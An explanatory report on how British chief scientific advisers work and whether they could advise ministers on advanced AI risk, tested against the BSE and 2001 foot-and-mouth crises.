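# Departmental chief scientific advisers as a source of advice on AI risk

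## What a departmental chief scientific adviser does

A departmental chief scientific adviser (CSA) is the senior scientist in a British ministry, who advises its ministers on scientific questions and checks how its officials use scientific evidence. Most ministries have one, as do the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The more senior Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. According to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*, the GCSA's post dates from 1966, when Harold Wilson gave it to the zoologist Solly Zuckerman as part of an effort to modernise the civil service. Prime ministers and some ministries had employed scientists before that, including Winston Churchill's divisive wartime adviser, Frederick Lindemann.

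Such advisers have since dealt with a fatal cattle disease, a volcanic ash cloud and two pandemics. Ministers now also need advice on the dangers of advanced AI, and whether these scientists are the right people to give it depends a good deal on how the post works.

The Secretary of State, a politician, heads a British government department, takes its decisions and answers for them in Parliament. The permanent secretary, a career civil servant, runs the organisation and normally stays when the government changes. The chief scientific adviser is also an official, but typically comes from a university or a company and goes back there afterwards.

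### Appointment and duties

The fullest official account of the job is the UK government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, last updated in March 2025. It says an adviser should usually be a distinguished scientist or engineer from outside government, and only exceptionally a serving official. Since 2018 ministers have agreed that departments must advertise all these posts externally. Advisers hold the rank of director or director general, one or two grades below the permanent secretary, and normally serve for three to five years. According to the government's *Chief Scientific Advisers Network in Action* (2025), the term is usually three years, with an option to extend to five in total.

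Job advertisements show the kind of person departments want. Civil Service World's *Department and agency hunt for chief scientific advisers* reported that the Department for Transport asked for "deep subject-matter expertise", standing in the international scientific community and the ability to convene respected expert groups. The energy department's advertisement, which Civil Service World also covered, asked for a record of peer-reviewed publication or its professional equivalent, and ideally experience of advising senior people in politically sensitive settings. The adviser cannot overrule anyone, and any authority the post has comes from knowledge, contacts and reputation. The holder must also speak with confidence well outside their own discipline, because a transport department's science runs from bridge engineering to air pollution.

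The first formal duty of a departmental chief scientific adviser is to advise the Secretary of State, the other ministers and the officials who write policy, and to do so directly. The official guidance also gives the adviser an "independent challenge function", which means testing whether the science behind a policy is sound and relevant, and objecting when it is not. The director of analysis manages the analysts whose work feeds into policy, while the adviser must be able to tell both analysts and policymakers that they have got something wrong.

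Advisers also loosely oversee the department's scientific advisory committees, standing panels of outside experts that each advise on one subject. The Institute for Government counts more than 70 such committees and councils across government, on subjects from the misuse of drugs to emergencies. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), the department funds the committee and supplies its secretariat but should respect its independence, and the committee's chair should have regular access to ministers as well as to the chief scientific adviser. Some committees report directly to ministers. This access to ministers matters when a committee's members know far more about the subject than the adviser does.

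The adviser is also accountable to the departmental board for ensuring that the department has a good research and development plan, and is responsible for the Areas of Research Interest, a published document that sets out the questions on which the department wants academics' help. Advisers must also ensure that the department has "futures analysis", including horizon scanning, the systematic search for developments that may matter in some years' time. This is how a department should learn of a new technology long before it causes an emergency.

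Much of the work is less dramatic than this. The first chief scientific adviser for policing found that forces had no good way of bringing in new technology, and set up small trials within individual taskforces before any wider purchase. The Treasury then allocated £240 million to police technology and research in the spring 2024 budget because, according to the UK government, it had more confidence that the police could manage the money. The government chose this case to show its advisers at their best, so it is a poor guide to the average. It does show an adviser changing how an organisation adopts technology, which is a different skill from warning ministers about a technology's dangers.

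### Who the adviser answers to

A departmental adviser answers to the department. The UK government's guidance does not name a line manager, but the permanent secretary usually fills that role. The permanent secretary settles the nature of the post before recruitment begins and discusses the adviser's grade, salary and objectives with the GCSA. The GCSA normally sits on the selection panel, helps to set objectives and contributes to performance reviews. The GCSA also leads the departmental advisers and meets them often, but does not manage them, and has no formal relationship with the devolved governments in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast.

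Under this arrangement, an adviser who thinks officials have misused evidence should first raise the concern through the department's internal hierarchy, and go to the GCSA only if necessary. The complaint therefore goes first to the organisation whose work is in question, though this may not be an obstacle for a confident adviser with a receptive permanent secretary. Parliament has inquired into how well the arrangement works in practice.

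The Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, and, according to the Institute for Government, also to the Prime Minister. No statute defines the post, unlike that of the chief medical officer, so a prime minister could narrow the job or stop listening to its holder without a change in the law. Professor Dame Angela McLean has held the post since April 2023. She is a mathematical biologist who models the spread of infections and was previously chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, according to the UK government's *Government Chief Scientific Adviser* page.

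McLean also heads the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the GCSA, runs the advisers' network and prepares science advice for emergencies. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the department GO-Science had worked with most closely. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet lists where the department's functions went. Science joined business and trade in a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister.

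The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) moved with the science portfolio to the business and science department. Its *About us* page describes it as operationally independent but part of that department for administrative purposes, and GO-Science still listed itself there in December 2026. The office that organises scientific advice is now in a different department from the institute that knows most about AI.

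Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported in September that the House of Commons was also about to reduce its science committee's remit to GO-Science alone. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had cut the number of Cabinet committees and sub-committees, the groups of ministers who take decisions binding on the whole government, from 12 to seven. None of the seven had a specific brief for science or technology, so outside an emergency the GCSA has no obvious group of ministers to take a scientific question to.

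### The Network

The departmental advisers meet every week with the GCSA as the Chief Scientific Advisers' Network (CSA Network). GO-Science provides the secretariat, and the advisers' deputies and supporting officials hold their own monthly meetings. In March 2025 the Network had 24 members, whom the UK government listed as follows.

| Part of government | Members |
|---|---|
| Centre | Government Chief Scientific Adviser |
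| Ministerial departments (15) | Business and Trade; Culture, Media and Sport; Education; Energy Security and Net Zero; Environment, Food and Rural Affairs; Science, Innovation and Technology; Transport; Work and Pensions; Health and Social Care; Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office; Treasury; Home Office; Defence; Justice; Housing, Communities and Local Government |
| Other bodies (5) | National Security and Intelligence; Health and Safety Executive; Food Standards Agency; Met Office (the weather service); National Police Chiefs' Council |
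| Devolved governments (3) | Northern Ireland Executive; Scottish Government; Welsh Government |

The Cabinet Office has no entry of its own, although it is now responsible for the government's AI strategy. The closest is the seat for national security and intelligence. UK government guidance allows the chief scientists of other agencies to attend when the subject calls for it, so an AI specialist could join a discussion without becoming a member. In May 2026, the UK government's *Chief Scientific Advisers* page listed interim holders for two of the 24 posts, those at Justice and Housing.

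The weekly meeting has no authority over departments, but it is valuable for the working relationships it creates. In four months during the Covid-19 pandemic, the energy and culture departments' advisers together designed and ran a research programme on how the virus might spread at large events. Its findings on ventilation and crowding helped venues to reopen.

### From a department to COBR and back

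The response to an emergency ordinarily starts in one ministry. British planners assign each major risk to a lead government department, whose own chief scientific adviser and committees supply the science at first. For catastrophic risks, the UK government's update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry describes internal plans that divide the work between the lead department and the Cabinet Office.

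If the emergency is serious enough to need central oversight, the Cabinet Office can activate COBR, the ministerial meetings in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms that direct the central government's response. COBR can then ask the GCSA to convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a temporary group of government experts and leading specialists from universities and industry. Its membership changes with the emergency, and departmental advisers may have to attend. SAGE examines the data, considers how the situation could develop, and looks for scientific or technical measures that might reduce the harm.

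The GCSA then takes SAGE's conclusions back to COBR so that ministers have one coordinated scientific view instead of many competing ones. Ministers make the decision, also considering matters that SAGE does not settle, such as cost or public consent.

COBR can also meet without SAGE. Under UK government guidance, it may then ask departmental advisers to advise it directly. This is quicker when an emergency falls clearly within one ministry, and the adviser probably already knows the relevant experts. But there is less scrutiny, because ministers receive one scientist's reading of the evidence without a panel having debated it. If an emergency affects several ministries, as a failure of widely used AI software might, someone also has to decide which ministry's adviser will speak.

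According to the Institute for Government, the GCSA can hold precautionary SAGE meetings before anyone has activated COBR, so SAGE can consider a threat that builds gradually without waiting for a declared crisis. Where national security is at stake, the GCSA must rely on a smaller circle of experts with security clearance, as happened after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. The same restriction would probably apply to much of the evidence about what an unreleased AI model could help an attacker do.

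### Planning for the worst plausible case

Most of these arrangements respond to events, but the National Risk Register is meant to anticipate them. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The GCSA and the CSA Network contribute to both. The Cabinet Office's 2023 edition covered 89 risks under nine themes, from terrorism to natural hazards. According to the Institute for Government, an event must have at least a one in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years to be included.

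For each risk, the planners write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the most severe version they judge plausible enough to prepare for, rather than a forecast. A government paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes how officials scored the risks. Expert groups, including panels on cyber security, natural hazards and behavioural science, helped to examine them. Once officials had agreed a scenario, the Cabinet Office's emergency planners sent departments a spreadsheet to fill in with its likelihood and impact. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page for the 2023 edition lists impact scores from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. Likelihood is the chance that the worst-case scenario itself will happen at least once in the assessment period.

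In the pandemic entry of the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), for example, planners assume an infection that gives symptoms to as much as half the population, or roughly 35 million people in Britain. They rate the impact as catastrophic and the likelihood as 5–25%, the second-highest band. Hospitals, employers and local councils can then plan for that many people being ill without knowing which germ is responsible.

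This method can cover new technology. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the register's 14 July edition added cyber-attacks on water systems and police systems, and a mass IT outage. But the method requires someone to estimate the probability of one defined event, which is easier for pandemics, which have happened before, than for harms from AI models that did not exist when the last edition was published.

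### Four tests

Advice on this kind of danger can fail at several points, and four tests cover most of them. The tests apply equally to a cattle disease and an AI model.

- **Access to ministers.** If a company will release a powerful model next month, a warning that takes three months to climb through a department is useless.
- **Independence.** The adviser may have to report that a technology is dangerous while the department is courting the firms that make it.
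- **Technical depth.** An adviser who cannot judge the evidence on a new system has to take its developer's word for what it can do.
- **Coordination with specialist bodies.** Knowledge of the newest systems sits with a small number of testers and researchers, and a minister will hear it in time only if somebody has already connected them to the department.

The written rules provide for direct access and independent challenge, and advisers can coordinate at the weekly meeting. These arrangements do least to ensure technical depth. Departments choose advisers for their standing and breadth of knowledge, and a field like AI may change almost completely during an adviser's three-to-five-year term.

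## BSE, 1986 to 2000

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Infected animals usually look healthy for about five years, then become nervous, stagger and die. Pathologists at the agriculture ministry's Central Veterinary Laboratory in Surrey recognised it as a new disease in November 1986. In March 1996 ministers announced that it had probably spread to people.

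Between 1986 and 2000 the government took scientific advice almost continuously. It consulted eminent outsiders and mostly followed their recommendations, so the case is harder to explain than if ministers had ignored their scientists.

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) was responsible for the farming industry and food safety. Its most senior vet, the Chief Veterinary Officer, advised the minister on animal disease and led the government vets who dealt with outbreaks. The Chief Medical Officer, the government's most senior doctor, worked in the Department of Health and advised on risks to people, but he had no control over farms or slaughterhouses. MAFF also had a chief scientist, David Shannon, whose group commissioned the ministry's research. Advice on whether BSE endangered people mostly bypassed him and went to ministers from the vets, the doctors and outside committees.

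### The first two years

In the first half of 1987 the laboratory's managers restricted what their staff could tell outsiders, including the Edinburgh researchers who specialised in this family of diseases. William Rees, the Chief Veterinary Officer, told ministers about BSE in June. By the end of the year the laboratory's epidemiologist, John Wilesmith, had traced the disease to meat and bone meal, a protein feed that rendering plants made from animal carcasses.

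Nick Brown, the agriculture minister in 2001, told the Commons that his predecessors had known of civil servants' concerns about a link with human health from 24 February 1988, and that the public had not heard of them (Hansard, 2001). In February 1988 officials proposed destroying sick cattle and compensating the owners, but the minister at the time, John MacGregor, was reluctant to pay. MAFF did not consult the Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, until March, some 16 months after the pathologists had recognised the disease. Acheson wanted an expert group, and ministers asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to chair it.

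In July 1988, without waiting for Southwood's advice, MAFF banned farmers from giving cattle and sheep any protein made from such animals. But farmers could still sell visibly sick cattle for human food that summer. At its first meeting, in June, Southwood's working party urged the government to destroy those cattle. MAFF began doing so in August, six months after its own officials had suggested it.

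The feed ban eventually ended the epidemic, though the long incubation period hid its effect for years. Figures from the World Organisation for Animal Health show 2,514 British cases in 1988 and 37,280 in 1992, the peak year. By 2000 the annual number had fallen to 1,443, and the total had reached about 180,000. More than 40,000 cattle born after the ban still caught the disease, largely because mills kept putting the meal in pig and poultry feed and made cattle feed on the same equipment. Experiments later showed that one gram of infected brain could infect a calf.

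### What Southwood wrote and what the public heard

Southwood's three colleagues were a virologist, a vet and a neurologist. All were distinguished, but none specialised in spongiform encephalopathies, the group of diseases that includes BSE. MAFF and the Department of Health published the Southwood report in February 1989.

The working party compared BSE with scrapie, a similar brain disease that British sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any sign that it infected people. It reasoned that cattle had probably caught BSE from sheep remains in their feed, so BSE would probably behave like scrapie. On the evidence then available, Southwood and his colleagues thought it "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health. They added that if they were wrong the implications would be "extremely serious", and that complete reassurance might take a decade or more,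 because such diseases develop very slowly in people.

This advice gave a probability, the consequences of being wrong, and the time it would take to find out. The group based the probability on the assumption that the government would keep sick cattle out of food. For the next seven years, ministers and officials quoted the probability and usually left out the rest.

According to Farmers Weekly's *BSE* (2000), the public inquiry later criticised Southwood's working party for not pointing out the possible risk to the human food chain from cattle that were still incubating the disease. Most beef cattle are slaughtered before they are three years old, so nearly all the infected animals that people ate would have looked healthy, and destroying the sick ones did not keep these animals out of the food supply. The working party did advise manufacturers to keep cattle offal out of baby food, which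 raised the question of why adults should go on eating it.

In June 1989 MAFF announced a ban on using cattle brain, spinal cord and certain other organs in any human food, and the ban took effect in England and Wales that November. It was probably the most important step anyone took to protect people from BSE. But according to Farmers Weekly, the inquiry found that the government had played down the ban's importance to human health when presenting it.

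The analogy with scrapie weakened in May 1990, when vets found a spongiform encephalopathy in a domestic cat. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so BSE might be able to infect species that scrapie could not. Acheson responded by stating that everyone could eat British beef safely. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the press. In December 1995 the Prime Minister, John Major, told the Commons that there was no scientific evidence that people could catch BSE.

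Major's statement was defensible when he made it, but misleading. If the human disease took ten years or more to appear, doctors would have seen hardly any cases by 1990 whether or not BSE could infect people. The lack of cases was therefore very weak evidence of safety. A cautious estimate based on an analogy had been restated as a lack of evidence of risk, and then as an assurance of safety, though scientists had found nothing new to justify the greater confidence.

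The way scientists write may be partly responsible. The Times Higher Education commentary *'Too secret...too late'* argued that so little was known about BSE that scientists had to speak of likelihoods, with caveats, and that this uncertainty allowed "a flexible administrative response and over-simplified reporting". Ministers could cite the serious consequences of an error to justify acting, or the low probability of harm to justify waiting. Southwood's group did not tell the government which findings, such as a cat developing a similar disease, should make it reconsider.

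The reassurance did practical harm because it also reached the people who had to apply the rules. Slaughterhouse workers and local inspectors who had heard that beef was safe had little reason to think lives depended on removing the spinal cord. When government vets began unannounced visits in 1995, they found nearly half the slaughterhouses were handling the banned offal improperly. A few had left pieces of spinal cord in carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat.

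### Committees that judged what was practicable

The virologist David Tyrrell chaired two more committees after Southwood's. The first, from February 1989, dealt with research. The second was a standing panel, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which the government created in April 1990. SEAC advised both MAFF and the Department of Health until 2011 and, unlike Southwood's group, included specialists in spongiform encephalopathies.

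Officials asked these scientists both what the evidence showed and what the government should do, so the scientists had to guess what industry could bear and what ministers would accept. Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, two policy researchers, report in *BSE: Risk, Science, and Governance* (2005) that Southwood's group had considered a wider ban on cattle brain in food. Southwood later explained that the group did not recommend one because it expected MAFF to refuse. Ministers therefore received a recommendation about baby food alone and could reasonably take it for the scientists' full opinion of the danger.

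SEAC had a similar difficulty with mechanically recovered meat, a paste that machines strip from bones, including the spine, and that manufacturers put into cheap burgers and sausages. In 1990 the committee saw no need to ban it, provided that slaughterhouses removed the spinal cord properly. Its members knew much more about brain disease than about the speed of a slaughter line. Inspections in 1995 showed that slaughterhouses were not always doing this. SEAC changed its advice, and that December, after people had eaten the product for five more years, the government banned the use of cattle spines to make it.

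Scientists can reasonably consider practicality, since a committee that ignores it may recommend things that nobody can carry out. But at MAFF the practical judgement was hidden inside the scientific one, so a minister could say that he was following expert advice when the experts had already softened it to suit him. According to The Independent, the inquiry concluded that an advisory committee should not water down its assessment of a risk for fear of alarming the public, and found that such watering down had happened repeatedly.

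### March 1996 and the Phillips Inquiry

One of the government's better decisions on BSE was to watch for human infection, even though it thought this unlikely. Since 1990 a unit in Edinburgh had looked for changes in the pattern of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare human spongiform encephalopathy that mostly affects older people. By early 1996 its doctors had found ten patients, all under 42, with an unusual form of the disease. SEAC concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. Stephen Dorrell, the Health Secretary, announced this to the Commons on 20 March.

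The European Union banned exports of British beef within a week, and the government later destroyed millions of cattle aged over 30 months. The new disease, variant CJD, had killed 80 people by October 2000, according to The Independent's *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances*. Nobody knew how many more would die. One estimate published that year put the upper limit at 136,000, but the eventual British total was 178.

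The Labour government elected in 1997 announced a public inquiry into BSE that December and set it up in January 1998. Lord Phillips of Worth Matravers, a senior judge, chaired it, and the other members were June Bridgeman, a former civil servant, and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a professor of pathology (BSE Inquiry, 2000). Their 16-volume report appeared on 26 October 2000, and the government set out the report's key conclusions to the Commons the same day (Hansard, 2000).

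Phillips and his colleagues concluded that the government had sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, and that it had tried so hard to prevent an alarmist reaction that the public felt betrayed in 1996. They did not find that the government had lied, or that MAFF had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. They thought most of the people who had dealt with BSE came out of the inquiry with credit.

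The Phillips inquiry mainly criticised how the government had handled uncertainty. Officials could see a risk to people and designed sensible precautions, but they took too little care over enforcing them because, in words quoted by The Independent, "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". Phillips also criticised the restrictions on information in 1987 and slow work inside government. He thought that ministers had sometimes sent questions to outside experts that their own officials could have settled faster, as with the destruction of sick cattle in 1988. For future diseases, he concluded that "uncertainty can justify action".

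Others reached harsher verdicts. In the Commons debate of February 2001, Brown spoke of political as well as institutional failings and said that a "culture of deregulation" had made the poor enforcement worse. He was describing his opponents' record, but the phrase came from Phillips. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone went further and argued that MAFF had used its committees to make decisions taken for commercial and political reasons look scientific. Their account fits what Southwood said about the wider ban, but it fits less well with the offal ban of 1989, when ministers went beyond what their advisers had asked for and imposed a cost on the industry.

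The officials had a serious defence. Scrapie was the natural comparison in 1988, and many competent scientists made it. MAFF banned the dangerous feed 20 months after its pathologists recognised the disease, and removed the riskiest organs from food six years before anyone could show that these organs had harmed people. Farmers Weekly reported that Phillips had asked readers to set his criticisms of individuals in context, and had remarked that those most active in dealing with BSE were the most likely to have made mistakes.

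The deaths do not prove that "most unlikely" was a careless estimate in 1989, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The inquiry's terms of reference required it to consider the state of knowledge at the time. By that standard, the stronger criticism concerns 1990, when officials already knew about the sick cat and Southwood's warning about the consequences of error but still allowed the reassurance to become firmer.

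### The 1997 guidelines and what changed

The government began to change its rules before the Phillips inquiry started work. In March 1997 Sir Robert May, a mathematical ecologist who had become Government Chief Scientific Adviser in 1995, issued *The Use of Scientific Advice in Policy Making*, a short set of guidelines for every department. He asked departments to identify early the issues on which they would need scientific advice, to consult a wide enough range of experts, including some from outside government, to publish the advice with the evidence behind it, and to be open about what remained uncertain. Each request corresponds to a failure in the handling of BSE.

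May could make requests of departments but could not instruct them. Times Higher Education reported during his term that he chaired a committee of departmental chief scientific advisers and looked at questions that crossed departments, but was not necessarily involved in the advice each department received. The advisers' remits, titles and influence also varied between departments. The guidelines had no legal force and relied on departments that had little practice in publishing their doubts. The government revised them in 2000 and added a code of practice for scientific advisory committees, the predecessor of the current code, at the end of 2001. Most departments gained a chief scientific adviser only after 2001, and ministers did not agree formal principles on advisers' independence until 2010.

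The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 and took over responsibility for food safety from MAFF. This was the largest structural change, and it addressed a conflict of interest, though six months later Phillips did not find that the conflict had corrupted policy. In its response to his report, carried by Just Food, the agency pledged never again to withhold vital information about food safety risks from the public, and said that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so".

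The government was slower to apply other lessons. Just Food reported that in September 2001 Ferguson-Smith told a science festival in Glasgow that the task force handling that year's foot-and-mouth epidemic had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations. He feared that the report would become a £26 million doorstop because it was too long for anyone to read. He had helped write it and so had reason to feel neglected, but his complaint concerned the same ministry's response to an emergency less than a year after publication.

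### BSE and the four tests

On paper, the system gave scientific advisers good access to ministers. The Chief Veterinary Officer and the Chief Medical Officer could both speak to ministers directly, and Southwood's report went straight to them. But the news of BSE took seven months to get from the laboratory to ministers and another nine to reach the Chief Medical Officer, who could not advise on the disease until then. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held that a departmental chief scientist needed a place in critical policy groups as well as access to the minister, according to Times Higher Education. A scientist in those groups at MAFF in 1987 might have asked about human health sooner.

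Independence is harder to score. The committees' members worked outside government, and Phillips did not find that the ministry had set out to favour producers. But scientists who trim their advice because they expect it to be refused lose some independence, even if nobody pressures them. MAFF's double responsibility made this more likely, because the ministry receiving the advice would also have to defend its cost to farmers.

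Technical depth was weakest at the start, when Southwood's group had no specialist in the disease family and the laboratory had kept its findings from the people in Edinburgh who could have helped. SEAC corrected this from 1990. But officials in both departments accepted Southwood's conclusions without checking the assumptions behind them, and the inquiry recommended that departments keep enough in-house expertise to understand and evaluate their committees' advice. Today's guidance gives chief scientific advisers a similar duty of independent challenge.

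The government's response to BSE was weakest on coordination. The Independent listed poor liaison between the agriculture and health departments among the inquiry's main findings. Research suffered too. Phillips recommended clearer responsibility for coordinating research into new diseases, according to a summary by the Health Foundation, a charity that studies health policy. Scientists had not satisfactorily completed some of the key experiments when his report came out, according to the commentary in Times Higher Education.

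## Foot-and-mouth disease, 2001

Less than four months after Lord Phillips reported on BSE, the same ministry faced another animal epidemic. Foot-and-mouth disease is a viral infection of cattle, sheep, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. It blisters their mouths and feet but seldom kills adults. It spreads very quickly, and infected countries lose much of their export trade in meat and livestock. Britain had not had a major epidemic since 1967–68.

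Ministers had taken their advice on BSE from vets, doctors and committees. About four weeks after the first confirmed case of foot-and-mouth in 2001, the GCSA himself, David King, persuaded the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, to adopt a policy based on computer models. King was a chemist who had taken the post in October 2000.

### The first five weeks

Vets suspected the disease at an Essex abattoir on 19 February 2001, and the animal disease laboratory at Pirbright in Surrey confirmed it the next day. According to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), at least 57 farms already had the virus. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) had planned for no more than ten infected farms at a time. The government vet Leonard Mansley, in *The Challenge of FMD Control in the 2001 UK FMD Epidemic*, traced the outbreak to a pig farm near Newcastle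 that fed its animals waste food. The wind probably carried the virus to sheep on a nearby farm, whose owner sent some of them to market. Infected sheep often show no signs, so dealers unknowingly sold and resold them around the country.

MAFF banned all livestock movements on 23 February. Its vets relied on the traditional method of stamping out, which means slaughtering the susceptible animals on each infected farm and on its "dangerous contacts", the farms that vets judge to have been exposed to infection. But there were too few vets. By 11 March MAFF had confirmed 164 cases, and more than 40,000 carcasses lay rotting in Cumbria, according to the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002). That day the minister, Nick Brown, told the BBC he was "absolutely certain" that the disease was under control. A day later his own scientists projected from their models, in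 an internal report, that there would be between 1,000 and 2,000 cases in all, and the final count was 2,026.

Several university epidemiologists were also modelling the outbreak, and Sir John Krebs, the head of the Food Standards Agency, helped bring them together. Ferguson-Smith, of the BSE inquiry, complained in The Independent's *Whitehall 'failed to learn from BSE crisis'* that he saw no effort to identify the best people for the task. The modellers met at the agency on 21 March, and King took a graph to the Cabinet committee handling the epidemic the same day.

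Cullerne Bown's *Former chief scientific adviser David King on pushing ministers to take evidence*, which reprints a 2005 interview with King, describes the graph's three curves. Curve A showed the virus infecting the entire national herd if control measures stayed as they were. Curve B showed it infecting about half the herd under somewhat stronger measures. Curve C showed the epidemic dying out quickly after a switch to determined culling. According to King, Blair chose curve C and told the meeting "we're going to do what Dave King says".

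COBR opened the next day, when there were 479 confirmed cases, and King announced the new culling policy on 23 March. His Science Group, the panel set up to advise on the epidemic, first met on 26 March, after the central decision had been made. It met daily for three weeks, and 31 times in all.

### What the models calculated

Epidemic modellers use the reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections each infection causes. In 2001 they counted farms, so R was the average number of other farms to which each infected farm passed the virus. An epidemic grows while R is above one and dies out if R stays below one.

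Fast slaughter matters because an infected farm gives off virus until its infected animals are dead. Suppose, with invented figures, that each infected farm infects 0.3 others a day and that vets need six days to find it and kill its animals. Each farm then infects 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 others, so R is 1.8, and 100 infected farms lead to 180 more, then another 324. If the vets cut the delay to four days, R falls to 1.2 and the epidemic still grows, but more slowly.

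Suppose that half of those new infections, 0.6 per farm, occur on adjoining farms. If vets slaughter the animals on all the adjoining farms soon enough to stop half of the infected ones from passing on the virus, R falls by 0.3 to 0.9. Then 100 infected farms infect 90 others, which infect 81, and the epidemic shrinks. The cull also leaves fewer susceptible animals nearby. However, vets kill the animals on many farms that never had the disease.

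This was the reasoning behind the "24/48" policy. Vets were to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours and those on adjoining farms within 48 hours. The killing on adjoining farms became known as the contiguous cull. Ministers had separately approved a cull of sheep within three kilometres of infected farms in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland. That cull did not come from the models.

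Four modelling teams sat on the Science Group. The most influential was from Imperial College London, whose members Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson published *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain* online on 12 April. They estimated R from the outbreak's data, allowing for the change in contact between farms after the movement ban. They predicted that faster slaughter would slow the epidemic, but that controlling it quickly would require more drastic measures, such as culling or vaccinating in a ring around infected farms.

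In *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (2016), Alex Donaldson, who ran the Pirbright laboratory and sat on the Science Group, objected to the biology in the Imperial model. He wrote that the model ignored which species a farm kept, although pigs, cattle and sheep differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how easily they catch it. It also assumed that a whole herd became infected at once and released virus at the maximum rate until it was culled.

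In *Dynamics of the 2001 UK foot and mouth epidemic* (2001), Matt Keeling and his colleagues instead simulated every farm separately, with its own location, size and mix of species, and with chance determining which farms caught the disease. Most infections in their model spread over short distances, but a few spread much farther. *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies*, by Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson of the Imperial team, appeared that autumn, after most of the slaughter was over. It reported that the species and number of animals on farms, and the scattering of farms' land across separate plots, were central to explaining why the disease spread differently between regions.

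### What the cull achieved

The last case came on 30 September, 221 days after the first. More than six million animals had been killed, over four million of them to control the disease and over two million for welfare reasons, many because the movement ban had stranded them. Vets had pre-emptively culled the livestock on 8,570 farms, about four for every infected farm. The National Audit Office put the direct cost at more than £3 billion to the public sector and more than £5 billion to private businesses, mostly in tourism.

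King argued that he had shown ministers a forecast, they had adopted the policy, and "curve C happened". *Wrong, but Useful* quotes his evidence to MPs, in which he also rejected the complaint that the policy came from "just a computer model", saying that the models had learned from this outbreak.

The best evidence for the cull came later, in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (2009). Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues adapted Keeling's model and simulated the epidemic many times under different policies.

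| Policy | Farms culled (average) | Length in days (average) |
|---|---|---|
| The actual epidemic | 10,598 | 220 |
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 | 346 |
| Contiguous cull aimed at the lowest-risk neighbours | 11,405 | 234 |
| Cull of every contiguous farm | 9,223 | 195 |

On these figures, culling neighbouring farms prevented more farm losses than it caused. But the simulated epidemics without the cull varied widely, from about 9,500 to 16,200 farms, and the true figure falls inside that range. The effect on the epidemic's length is clearer, since nearly all the simulated epidemics without the cull lasted longer than the real one. Tildesley and colleagues also found that vets had mostly killed small flocks of sheep, although cattle farms were at greater risk, and that this poor targeting led to the loss of 1,000 to 2,000 extra farms. Keeling was one of the paper's authors, so he was partly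 testing his own earlier work.

Veterinary critics argued that the spread between farms had peaked before the contiguous cull began. Confirmed cases peaked nationally around 27 March, and because an animal takes about five days to show signs, Mansley reckoned that spread had peaked by 22 March. The cull began between 26 and 29 March, depending on the account. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, concluded that stamping out and the movement ban had already brought the disease under control, and called the models "severely flawed". They objected, among other things, that the models used data from dissimilar epidemics and inaccurate records of farm animals. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, put the number of animals killed at about ten million and accused the modellers of "scientific opportunism".

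The critics also disputed how the virus travelled. According to Mansley, more than half of infections in Cumbria spread further than 1.5 kilometres, beyond the reach of a cull of adjoining farms. Officials never fully carried out the contiguous cull in the north of the county, yet cases there rose and fell as they did elsewhere. North Cumbria is the nearest thing to a comparison group, though the separate sheep cull was removing sheep from many of the same areas.

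If the critics' dates are right, the contiguous cull cannot have started the epidemic's decline, and curve A, in which existing measures failed completely, was badly wrong. Cases would then have fallen much as in curve C whether or not the cull was working. But an early peak does not prove that the cull was useless, because R can stay just below one for months. Slaughter on infected farms was also getting faster, and the army reached Devon and Cumbria between 19 and 21 March. So much changed in one week that the case records alone cannot show how much each measure contributed. The cull probably shortened the epidemic, but the claim that the cull ended it is much weaker.

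### Two inquiries

The businessman Iain Anderson, who was not related to Roy Anderson of the Imperial team, chaired the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry, which reported in July 2002. He credited the culls of healthy animals with a "contribution to disease control", and considered the opening of COBR and Blair's personal involvement pivotal. But he called the government's decision-making "haphazard and messy", especially on extending the cull. According to The Independent, he was frustrated that he could not find out who had decided to extend it. King's interview suggests an answer, but the inquiry, which had access to officials and ministers, found no clear record.

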